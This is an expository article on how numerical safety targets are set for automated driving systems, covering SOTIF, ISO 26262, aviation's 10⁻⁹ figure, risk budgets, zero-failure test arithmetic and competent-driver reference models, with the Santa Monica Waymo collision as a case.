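# Safety targets for rare, severe failures in learned perception and planning systems

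## The problem and its basic terms

A safety target limits how often, or in what circumstances, a machine may fail in a way that seriously hurts someone. Aviation engineers have long used numerical targets of this kind, but these have proved difficult to apply to an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver while active. Severe failures are rare, so evidence about them builds up slowly. The parts of the system that perceive the road and plan the car's motion are also trained models, and their makers cannot list in advance every way the models may fail.

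### A child behind a parked van

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 12 metres ahead of a driverless car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second). Cameras and other sensors record the scene. A perception model turns the recordings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian". A planner, also a trained model, turns that list into a path and a speed for the next few seconds, which a controller converts into steering and braking. Hard braking on a dry road (about 7 metres per second squared) stops the car in roughly 4 metres. That leaves about one second to detect the child, plan a response and apply the brakes.

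Several things can go wrong in that second even when every sensor, chip and line of code works as built. The training data may have included few children half hidden by a van, so the perception model's confidence stays below the detection threshold for an extra half second, during which the car travels nearly 4 metres. Or the model may detect the child at once but merge her with the van, so the planner receives a single stationary object at the kerb. The planner may also make a mistake when perception is correct. It learned from human driving in which people beside parked vans mostly stay there, so it brakes gently when only hard braking would be enough. If the child appears 6 metres ahead instead of 12, only a quarter of a second remains, and the mistake, if there was one, came earlier, when the car passed the van at 17 mph.

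A similar event took place in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a 9-year-old who had come out between stopped vehicles in a school zone. She reported minor injuries. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, operated the car. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a reference driver, a model of a competent, attentive human driver that engineers compare with a system in the same scenario.

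Neither account mentions a broken part, but the vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), still opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) states that the purpose is to find out whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. That question is about what the designers intended the car to do near schools, so comparing reactions once the child is in view does not answer it.

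### Causes without faults

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed circuit or a software bug. The newer ISO 21448, now in its 2022 edition (ISO, 2022), covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning safety from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design or specification that causes dangerous behaviour although nothing has broken. The circumstance that sets it off, such as low sun or an unusual load, is a triggering condition.

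Triggering conditions are part of scenarios. A scenario is a description of a sequence of events in traffic, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, in which speeds, distances and timing can vary. An encounter is one occurrence of a scenario, on the road or in simulation. Sorting real events into scenarios takes judgement. For example, the NTSB's account of the Santa Monica event describes a queue of cars at a stop sign, while NHTSA's describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV.

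Two more terms come from aviation. A failure condition is a named dangerous outcome at the level of the whole vehicle or aircraft, whatever caused it, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". A failure mode is a particular way a component fails that can lead to that outcome. In the van example, the late detection and the merged objects are different failure modes of perception that lead to the same failure condition.

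A single situation on the road can lead to injury in several ways, each with its own probability. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) gives the example of a truck carrying plates of ice. The ADS in the car behind is poor at recognising loads (the functional insufficiency), so when the ice is present (the triggering condition), the car does not increase its distance. The short gap is a hazard, a potential source of harm, but nobody gets hurt unless the ice falls. If the ADS also copes badly with falling loads, the fall becomes another triggering condition. The car swerves, and the outcome depends on whether there is a vehicle in the next lane or ice on the road. An analyst who enters "ice on trucks" as a single line in a table will miss some of these possibilities.

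### Why a trained model has no specification

With conventional software, engineers specify what each component must do and then check the code against the specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what such a specification would contain for recognising a pedestrian. Rules for the whole vehicle, such as obeying the speed limit and not hitting people, are easy enough to write. But nobody can write out the rule that maps millions of pixel values to the label "pedestrian" for every posture, outfit and half-hidden limb. Developers therefore supply examples, and training produces the rule. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats this as a strength of neural networks, since it suits them to problems that are hard to specify in detail. As a result, the intended behaviour is only implicit in the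 data and the training set-up.

Using a training set in place of a specification weakens the safety argument. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's safety requirements completely and verify each refinement against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is a poor substitute because a specification covers an unlimited number of inputs, whereas a training set covers only its own examples. Those examples may not represent the road, and they usually include few dangerous cases because such cases are rare. Salay and Czarnecki also scored the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods of each kind remain usable. With a specification but a network that engineers cannot interpret, only about a quarter of the verification methods remain usable, compared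 with nearly all of the testing methods. These scores depend on their own reading of each method, but it is hard to dispute that safety assurance for a trained model relies much more on testing.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

How much an engineer can check inside an ADS depends on how it is built. In a modular system, perception, prediction, planning and control are separate parts that pass defined outputs to one another. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit this design with clear objectives for each module and failures that are relatively easy to interpret. Its weakness is the interfaces between modules. Developers may tune a detector to a score that has little to do with planning, and the planner may work from a late or simplified summary that omits information the sensors captured. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety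 for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a crash of this kind, in which a robotaxi hit the rear half of a long articulated bus it was following. The robotaxi had detected both halves, but its tracking software kept the front half and disregarded the rear.

An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping from sensor input to driving output. Early versions went straight from camera image to steering command. Most current ones keep some internal structure, such as object lists or maps of occupied space, but as Guan and colleagues explain, developers train that structure to serve the final plan. The contrast with modular systems is therefore largely one of degree. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but retains explicit objects and road elements. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai,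 a Waymo vice president, warns that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, though the view may still be right.

In a modular design, engineers can set a safety target for a single component, such as "the detector shall miss no more than one pedestrian in so many", whereas a pure end-to-end design has no separate components to which such a target could apply. Even in a modular design, someone has to derive the number. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, assumes this derivation is already complete, and that it is not complete for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may hand control back to a person.

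### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

Makers first define an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. ISO 21448 then divides the relevant scenarios into four areas. A scenario is "hazardous" if it causes hazardous behaviour in the system under study, so a scenario that is hazardous for one car can be harmless for another. The examples below are invented.

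| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a child steps out in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Area 2: a child steps out against low sun, and tests show late detection |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a child steps out pushing a scooter; nobody has tested this, and the car would stop | Area 3: a child steps out carrying a large mirror; nobody has thought of this, and the car would not stop |

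Safety work moves scenarios around this table. Identifying a hazard makes an unknown hazardous scenario known, and mitigating the hazard makes the scenario safe (*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, 2022). Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand situations that almost never occur may pose less risk than one ordinary situation at a junction.

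Residual risk is the risk that remains after the makers have applied their safety measures. Makers can evaluate known scenarios one by one, but they need statistical evidence for unknown hazardous ones. They also need scenario coverage, which is how much of the range of situations in the ODD the tests represent. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that ISO 21448 contains 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

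### Risk in one scenario and risk across all driving

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish microscopic risk, the risk a system poses in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, its average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. Exposure connects the two:

failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter

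How much a scenario adds to an ADS's overall failure rate depends on how often it comes up. If the ADS fails in one encounter out of 1,000, a scenario that comes up once in 10 hours adds one failure per 10,000 hours, while one that comes up once in 100,000 hours adds one per 100 million. A good average can therefore hide very poor behaviour in a rare scenario. Conversely, many individually tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one. Koopman and Widen note that car makers using ISO 26262 tend to check that no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, with no explicit requirement to work out the total. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends summing the risks.

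An acceptance criterion is the level of risk, or other condition, that counts as acceptable, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. A validation target is the test result or amount of testing that makers use to argue that they have met the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of a given length. A per-scenario target limits failures or harm in one class of scenario, usually per encounter.

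### The zero-failure rule

How long does the endurance run have to be? Assume that hazardous events follow a Poisson model, in which they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *t* hours is then

P(no events) = e^(−λt)

Let *r* be the highest acceptable rate. A system with a true rate of *r* or worse completes a clean run with probability at most e^(−rt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the tester makes the run long enough that such a system would pass no more than 5% of the time:

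e^(−rt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

Betschinske and colleagues take the same formula, with distance in place of hours, from an annex to ISO 21448. For *r* = 10⁻⁷ per hour, a figure in the tradition of aviation's numerical targets, the formula requires 30 million hours without an event. That would take one car about 3,400 years of driving day and night, and a fleet of 1,000 cars nearly three and a half years. The well-known mileage studies apply similar reasoning to human crash rates. Axios reports that Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 10 million hours, and the software changed during that time.

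Even a system ten times safer than required has about a one-in-four chance of failing the test by having at least one event during the run. The tester can decide beforehand to tolerate one event, which raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, but cannot extend the test after a failure, because that gives unsafe systems extra chances to pass. The constant event rate is also a strong assumption, since a software update or a move to a snowier city can change the rate. The test hours are weak evidence if the routes leave out much of the ODD.

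Conditioning on a scenario saves testing time only if engineers can stage the encounters on a track or in a simulator. Suppose children step out in front of the car once in 10,000 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for that scenario then allows one failure per 1,000 encounters, and by the same rule, engineers need 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waiting for those on the road still takes 30 million hours. If engineers stage them instead, they have to show that the staged children resemble real ones and that the estimate of exposure is right. If the estimates of exposure and of the failure rate per encounter each hold at 95% confidence, the combined result is guaranteed only at 90%.

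### Four views of the target

Some engineers follow aviation, setting a total risk budget for the vehicle and dividing it among listed failure conditions. Others set a standard for each scenario and ask whether the automated driving system does at least as well as a competent, attentive driver. Others hold that convincing evidence comes from comparing the system's crash rate in real driving with that of human drivers on the same roads. A more sceptical group assumes that any list of failures or scenarios is incomplete, and wants targets that allow for failures nobody has thought of.

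Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers can split a vehicle-level target between perception and planning, and whether they can measure scenario coverage well enough to trust the measurement. It is also about whether simulation can estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe, and whether its results hold on the road. A company that wants to deploy a system has to take a position on these questions in its safety case, a structured argument, with claims and evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

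## Dividing a risk budget among listed failures

Suppose a government tolerates one death per 10 million hours of automated driving. Engineers who follow aviation practice treat that figure as a budget. They list the dangerous outcomes the vehicle could produce, give each one a share of the budget, and design and test the vehicle until every outcome stays within its share.

One advantage of dividing a risk budget is that someone has to write down how many deaths are tolerable, which a company can otherwise avoid doing. Every lower-level target follows from that figure by arithmetic, so a reviewer who thinks a target is too lax can find the assumption responsible and dispute it. The shares also show engineers where to work, since halving a risk that uses 30% of the budget achieves far more than halving one that uses 1%. A claim that the system stays within its share is also testable, unlike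 a promise to be as safe as possible.

### The origin of 10⁻⁹

Aviation's best-known safety number, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, came out of a short calculation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts it in an appendix to its current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). When British regulators assessed Concorde in the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from the design of the aircraft's systems. The systems of a new aircraft should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. To check that total, someone would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave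 each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same derivation in its guidance on equipment and systems, published with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and calls the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary.

The target therefore depends on the assumed length of the list. With 1,000 conditions, the limit for each would be 10⁻¹⁰. If an aircraft had 1,000 conditions and each only just met 10⁻⁹, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, which is the regulators' starting figure for all causes together. The International Federation of Airworthiness nevertheless repeats the 100-condition calculation in discussing electric vertical take-off aircraft, and EASA plans to apply the same 10⁻⁹ limit to these aircraft when they carry passengers over congested areas. A small electric aircraft may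 not have the same number of failure conditions as Concorde.

Less severe failure conditions have looser limits:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

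Aviation regulators have never relied on these numbers alone. They do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated value below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. The FAA states that the values are not accident-rate goals and that they apply only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. A pump with a known failure rate is one example.

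Design mistakes, unlike hardware failures, have no measurable rate. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a process of specifying, reviewing and verifying that becomes stricter as the possible consequences get worse. A trained perception model fits neither approach well. Engineers can measure how often it misses objects, as they can with hardware failures, but the frequency depends on what is in front of the camera. They also cannot remove the misses one by one, as they would bugs.

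Aviation bodies have so far responded to machine learning mainly by adding to the development process. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which reached its second issue in 2024, covers systems that assist a human or work alongside one. It adds "learning assurance", which includes requirements on how well the data represent the operating conditions, how developers train the model, and how they show that it performs well on data not used in training. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE drafted ARP6983/ED-324, a development process for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Neither document replaces the table of severities and probabilities, so a developer still has to connect a model's measured error rate to a limit such as 10⁻⁹.

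### Integrity levels in cars

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults, uses graded levels instead of a risk budget like aviation's. An analyst rates each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, reproduces the standard's classes. The highest exposure class is for situations that take up more than 10% of operating time, and the highest controllability class is for events that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid. A fixed table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or into ordinary quality management if the risk is low. The highest rating on all three gives level D, and lowering any one of them by a class lowers the level by one. The level determines which development methods the standard recommends or requires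 (*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Engineers following this ISO 26262 procedure never calculate how often the dangerous behaviour may occur, although the standard does limit random hardware failures to fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D. *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises the standard for handling risk only implicitly and argues for an explicit representation. The implicit approach does have a practical reason. Engineers have no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically, so they rely on methods that worked in past projects, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system.

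The levels work best when a driver is paying attention. In the lane-keeping example from BMW's framework, a steering limiter built to level D prevents violent swerves, and the driver corrects any gentle drift that remains. Without an attentive driver, perception has to be good enough on its own. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, but intensive testing will always turn up violations of a requirement such as detecting any pedestrian within 50 metres and locating them to within a metre. Engineers therefore need a numerical limit on how many violations are tolerable.

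### Choosing the total

Engineers usually justify the total by one of four rationales:

| Rationale | Rule |
|---|---|
| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Reduce the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| GAMAB or GAME (French for "globally at least as good" or "equivalent") | The new system as a whole must be at least as safe as the existing one |
| MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) | The new system must not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group least likely to die |
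| Positive risk balance | Using the system must lead to fewer injuries and deaths than human driving |

ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) does not set a total risk budget, so regulators usually combine it with an upper limit. MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) derives a total from the natural death rate, which railway practice takes as 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. It assumes that each person lives with about 20 technical systems and allows each system 10⁻⁵, so this result also depends on an assumed count.

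GAMAB and positive risk balance are both comparisons. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe the first as a comparison with existing or previous systems and the second as a comparison with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human. BMW's framework turns the second into an inequality for each level of injury:

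k × (system's injury rate) < (human injury rate), with k > 1

The factor k is a safety margin. The framework counts only crashes that the system causes, not those that result from other people's misconduct and that the system could not have prevented. In an illustrative calculation for motorway traffic jams, human drivers have 10 fatal injuries in 10⁹ hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. With k = 2, the system would have to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Slow motorway traffic is relatively safe for human drivers, so a maker who restricts the system to easy conditions faces a stricter comparison.

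The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) also takes a comparative approach, defining unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of manual driving in comparable services and situations. A footnote in the version adopted in 2022 gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. In the Joint Research Centre's guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that this figure is only an example. Manufacturers may use other metrics and derive a threshold better suited to their own service and operational design domain.

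This 10⁻⁷ measures something different from aviation's 10⁻⁷. The aviation figure limits serious accidents caused by the aircraft's systems, while the EU figure counts deaths among road users and is based on crashes of every cause. The EU figure is also looser than the alternatives above. It is ten times the human rate in BMW's traffic-jam example, and a passenger who rode for 500 hours a year and bore the whole risk would face a yearly chance of death of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the MEM limit. A maker who simply adopts the EU figure may therefore fail the comparison that the regulation requires.

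### Budgeting incidents instead of causes

Engineers must next decide what to list. In aviation, analysts list failure conditions and work out which component failures could cause each one. For a car with trained models, the list of possible causes seems endless. In 2020, Fred Warg and colleagues proposed the Quantitative Risk Norm, which avoids the need to list them. It sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as severe injury, and divides that frequency among types of incident, such as a collision with a pedestrian in a given range of impact speeds. Every collision involves some object and some speed, so engineers can define incident types that cover all collisions without knowing the causes.

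*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies the idea to pedestrians. It uses Swedish injury data and an estimate of total hours driven to set a minimum average time between accidents. This minimum varies with impact speed, which largely determines how severe the injury is. The paper then assumes an average time between encounters with pedestrians, one for urban roads and one for highways. Dividing that time by the required time between accidents gives the highest acceptable probability of impact per encounter.

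The budget itself then does not specify causes, but the assumption about how often pedestrians appear still depends on scenarios. A complete list of incident types does not give engineers a complete list of situations to test.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A pedestrian of any age steps out from behind a parked vehicle into the path of an ADS. The total budget is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and the makers give this scenario 2% of it, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Such an encounter happens once in 1,000 hours, and 5% of the collisions kill the pedestrian. The per-scenario target is

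collisions allowed per encounter = (total budget × share) ÷ (encounters per hour × chance of death per collision)

= (10⁻⁷ × 0.02) ÷ (10⁻³ × 0.05) = 4 × 10⁻⁵

or one collision in 25,000 encounters. The Quantitative Risk Norm leads to the same result, since 1,000 hours between encounters divided by 25 million hours between collisions is also 4 × 10⁻⁵. By the zero-failure rule, engineers need 3 ÷ (4 × 10⁻⁵) = 75,000 encounters without a collision to support the claim with 95% confidence. On the road that would take 75 million hours.

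BMW's framework multiplies the probability of a mistake by the probability that the mistake leads to a collision. If half of all late reactions end in a collision, the system can react late in up to 8 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters and stay within its budget.

Changing one input at a time moves the target a long way:

| Change to the example | Collisions allowed per encounter | Collision-free encounters needed |
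|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 75,000 |
| Total budget of 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 750,000 |
| Share of 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
| One encounter per 100 hours | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 750,000 |
| One encounter per 10,000 hours | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,500 |
| 15% of collisions fatal | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 225,000 |
| 1% of collisions fatal | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 |
| A fifth of the total budget held in reserve | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94,000 |

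Errors in the inputs compound because the inputs are multiplied together. If encounters are twice as common as the makers believed and collisions are three times as deadly, the makers need 450,000 clean encounters instead of 75,000.

The table also shows how a design change can reduce risk more than testing can. A car that slows down beside parked vehicles hits fewer people and kills a smaller proportion of those it hits. Under BMW's framework, engineers can accept a small risk, add a safety requirement, or change the product so that the situation becomes rarer or less harmful. Changing the product usually reduces risk the most, according to the framework.

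The last row of the table reserves part of the budget for scenarios that nobody has listed. This is sensible because, according to BMW's framework, no known method can claim a complete list of hazards. Reserving a fifth of the budget adds only 25% to the testing. But the size of the reserve is a guess, since the calculation doesn't show whether the unlisted scenarios will use 1% of the budget or exceed all of it.

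### Who sets the shares

The calculation doesn't justify the 2% either. The makers could divide the budget equally, as the British regulators did, or in proportion to the deaths that each kind of crash causes among human drivers. They could also give more to the scenarios that are hardest to improve, which keeps costs down but may put particular people at greater risk. Moving part of the budget from crashes that kill passengers to crashes that kill pedestrians keeps the total the same but puts more of the risk on people who did not choose to ride.

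DGITM concludes that separate safety demonstrations for groups such as pedestrians, or for conditions such as night driving, would soon become too numerous to carry out. It prefers a single overall objective, with makers also disclosing the resulting level of safety at night, in rain and so on. Disclosure would let outsiders see a lopsided allocation of risk, but would not prevent one.

### How good the inputs are

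Exposure is probably the least certain number in the example. Suppose the figure of one encounter per 1,000 hours comes from ten encounters in 10,000 hours of driving. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is then about 1.7 per 1,000 hours, which raises the requirement from 75,000 clean encounters to about 127,000. That increase is manageable, but for a scenario that comes up once in a million hours, the makers would need 10 million hours of driving to see it ten times.

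Exposure estimates also depend on the roads driven. In a case study in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Erwin de Gelder and colleagues estimated exposure from experienced drivers following a prescribed route. Such estimates are reliable for that route, but an ODD usually includes many other roads.

Outsiders will find these figures hard to check. DGITM notes that designers rate the frequency of their own scenarios, and that third-party assessors will still only partly understand the designers' analysis because working through each company's choices takes so much effort. It discusses having assessors recalculate the safety level on a standard set of scenarios with officially fixed frequencies, but cautions that this set would need to be based on data.

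In aviation, the FAA publishes a table of probabilities that applicants may use without further justification, such as 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for the strongest gusts in the design rules. Analysts should usually assign a probability of 1 to conditions the designers planned for, such as flying in cloud, so they can't lower the estimated risk because those conditions are uncommon. A similar table for road vehicles would remove much of the makers' freedom to choose convenient figures.

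A severity estimate can also mislead when it comes from crashes in different conditions. The 5% chance of death might come from statistics on human crashes, which happen both by day and at night. If the ADS sees well by day and poorly at night, most of its collisions will happen in the dark, perhaps at higher speeds, where the chance of death might be 15%. The system could then meet its target of 4 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter and still kill three times as many people as its share allows. In its framework, BMW warns about this kind of error, which arises when several of the multiplied probabilities depend on the same circumstance, and suggests cautious estimates, narrower scenarios or a more detailed model as remedies.

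### Why adding up the risks can mislead

Engineers eventually have to add up the parts of a risk budget to check that they stay within the total. Op den Camp and de Gelder estimate total risk by multiplying exposure, crash probability and consequences for each scenario, then summing over the whole ODD. DGITM similarly sums frequency times severity and requires the result to stay below a reference value. Ciuffo and colleagues also describe combining residual risks into a single global figure, but they warn that simply adding up the risks from functional insufficiencies can lead to wrong conclusions, because the relevant failures generally occur in unusual, rare conditions.

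A calculation shows how the addition can go wrong. Suppose the makers list 50 scenarios, give each 2% of the budget, and see no collisions in any of the 50 zero-failure tests. Adding the 50 observed rates gives a total risk of zero, which nobody should believe. Adding the 50 upper limits gives the full 10⁻⁷, which is far too pessimistic. A system that causes *R* deaths per hour in total would pass all 50 tests with probability

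e^(−3*R*/(2 × 10⁻⁹))

The probability of getting 50 clean results is practically zero if the total risk *R* is 10⁻⁷, and reaches 5% if *R* is 2 × 10⁻⁹. Fifty clean results therefore support, with 95% confidence, a total risk of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is a fiftieth of the budget.

That figure assumes that the exposure and severity estimates are exact, that the test encounters resemble real ones, and that no scenario is missing from the list. More testing of the same kind would not correct errors in these assumptions. The sum is still worth calculating, because a total above the budget is a clear reason not to deploy. A total below the budget is much weaker evidence in favor of deploying, since it depends on a complete list and accurate estimates.

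### Rare situations and the average

Even with perfect figures, the method allows the system to behave worse in rarer scenarios, which many people would reject. In the pedestrian example, if the encounter happened only once in 25 million hours, the allowed number of collisions per encounter would reach 1. The car could hit every pedestrian who stepped out and still stay within its 2% share. BMW's framework explicitly allows engineers to accept dangerous behaviour that happens every time a scenario occurs, if the scenario uses only a small fraction of the total budget.

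This is a reasonable way to minimise deaths, because effort spent on an extremely rare situation might save more lives elsewhere. But it would be hard to defend to the family of a pedestrian killed in a crash that any attentive driver would have avoided. DGITM therefore supplements the weighted total with specific scenarios that the system must handle correctly, however rare they are. It treats traffic law the same way, because a probabilistic target for stopping at stop signs would mean accepting in advance that the car will sometimes drive through them.

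## Judging each scenario against a competent driver

DGITM adds a few must-pass scenarios to its weighted total, but a regulator could make such scenarios the whole standard. An ADS would then have to avoid every collision that a competent, attentive driver would have avoided in the same situation. Nobody would have to choose a tolerable number of deaths or divide it among scenarios. A pedestrian in a rare situation would get the same protection as one in a common situation, because the standard would not depend on how often the situation occurs. Courts already judge drivers in roughly this way. Investigators could apply the same test to a single crash of an automated car, which they could not do with a budget of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

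In 2019, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the safety vision that automated vehicles, within the domain where they operate, should cause no injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Engineers have since tried to define "foreseeable" and "preventable" numerically.

### Foreseeable and preventable

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to judge scenarios against a competent driver. It sorts accidents by whether they are foreseeable and whether a competent driver could prevent them. The safety evaluation covers only accidents that are both foreseeable and preventable, and any such accident means the system is not safe enough. If an accident is foreseeable but not preventable, the system must reduce the harm. Makers should collect unforeseen but preventable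 events and learn from them, and insurance covers the rest.

To work out what is foreseeable, the association starts from the ways in which physics and traffic can disturb a car:

| Disturbance | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The sensors cannot detect objects correctly | Fog, low sun, a bicycle rack blocking a sensor |
| Traffic | Another road user gets in the way | A car cutting in, a car ahead braking hard |
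| Vehicle control | The car does not move as commanded | Crosswind, ice, a burst tyre |

For traffic between two vehicles, the association combines four kinds of road, three manoeuvres by the automated car and the possible movements of the other vehicle into 58 scenarios. Engineers then record real traffic with instrumented cars and roadside cameras, extract every example of each scenario, and estimate how often each combination of speeds and distances occurs. Combinations above a chosen probability threshold count as foreseeable. The association says this threshold should reflect social acceptability, so someone has to decide how rare an event must be before makers may ignore it.

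Engineers simulate a reference driver within the foreseeable range, and the ADS must avoid every collision that this driver avoids. They then add perception disturbances to the same traffic scenarios, and the whole system must still do at least as well as the driver. For vehicle control, the association counts a disturbance as preventable if the tyres need no more than 75% of the available grip.

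ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based evaluation, uses the same three kinds of disturbance but does not require a reference driver. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, quote a draft of the standard under which makers can either cap the rate of hazardous behaviour or require the system to match a reference model. They favour combining the two, because the cap limits total risk and the reference model keeps any single scenario from contributing too much of it.

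### Where the boundary falls in one cut-in

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Adopted in 2021, it was the first global regulation for approving an ADS, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. It offers two reference drivers as guidance on which collisions are preventable. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, set out the parameters of both. The first, which comes from the Japanese association's work, behaves as follows when a slower car moves over from the next lane:

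1. The driver notices the cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and getting the brakes to act takes another 0.75 seconds.
3. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away at the current closing speed.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, and stays there.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the other car at a steady 20, so the closing speed *v* is 10. Assume also that the other car is fully in the way by the time the gap closes. The smallest gap at which the reference driver avoids a collision, measured when the other car leaves the centre of its lane, is

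gap = 1.15*v* + (0.6*v* − 0.46) + (*v* − 2.28)² ÷ (2 × 7.6)

The three terms are, in order, the distances lost while the driver reacts, while braking builds up, and under full braking. Here they are 11.5, 5.5 and 3.9 metres, about 21 metres in total. The 2-second condition makes no difference, since less than a second remains when the driver is ready to brake.

If the other car cuts in 25 metres ahead, the ADS must therefore avoid it. At 15 metres the reference driver hits it at a closing speed of about 9 metres per second, so a collision counts as unpreventable. The boundary moves when the inputs change:

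| Case | Smallest preventable gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 21 m |
| Closing speed of 5 m/s | 9 m |
| Closing speed of 20 m/s | 55 m |
| Driver takes 0.8 s to judge the risk | 25 m |
| Brakes reach only 6.8 m/s² | 22 m |
| Total reaction time of 0.3 s, as a machine might achieve | 12.5 m |

The Japanese association tested 20 ordinary drivers in a simulator. They took about 0.8 seconds to judge the first cut-in and 0.4 seconds the second time, when they were expecting one. The association chose 0.4 seconds, so its reference driver is always ready for a cut-in. It also took its braking limit from drivers with safe-driving training, since ordinary drivers reached only 6.8 metres per second squared. The 0.75-second delay is the figure Japanese police and courts commonly use.

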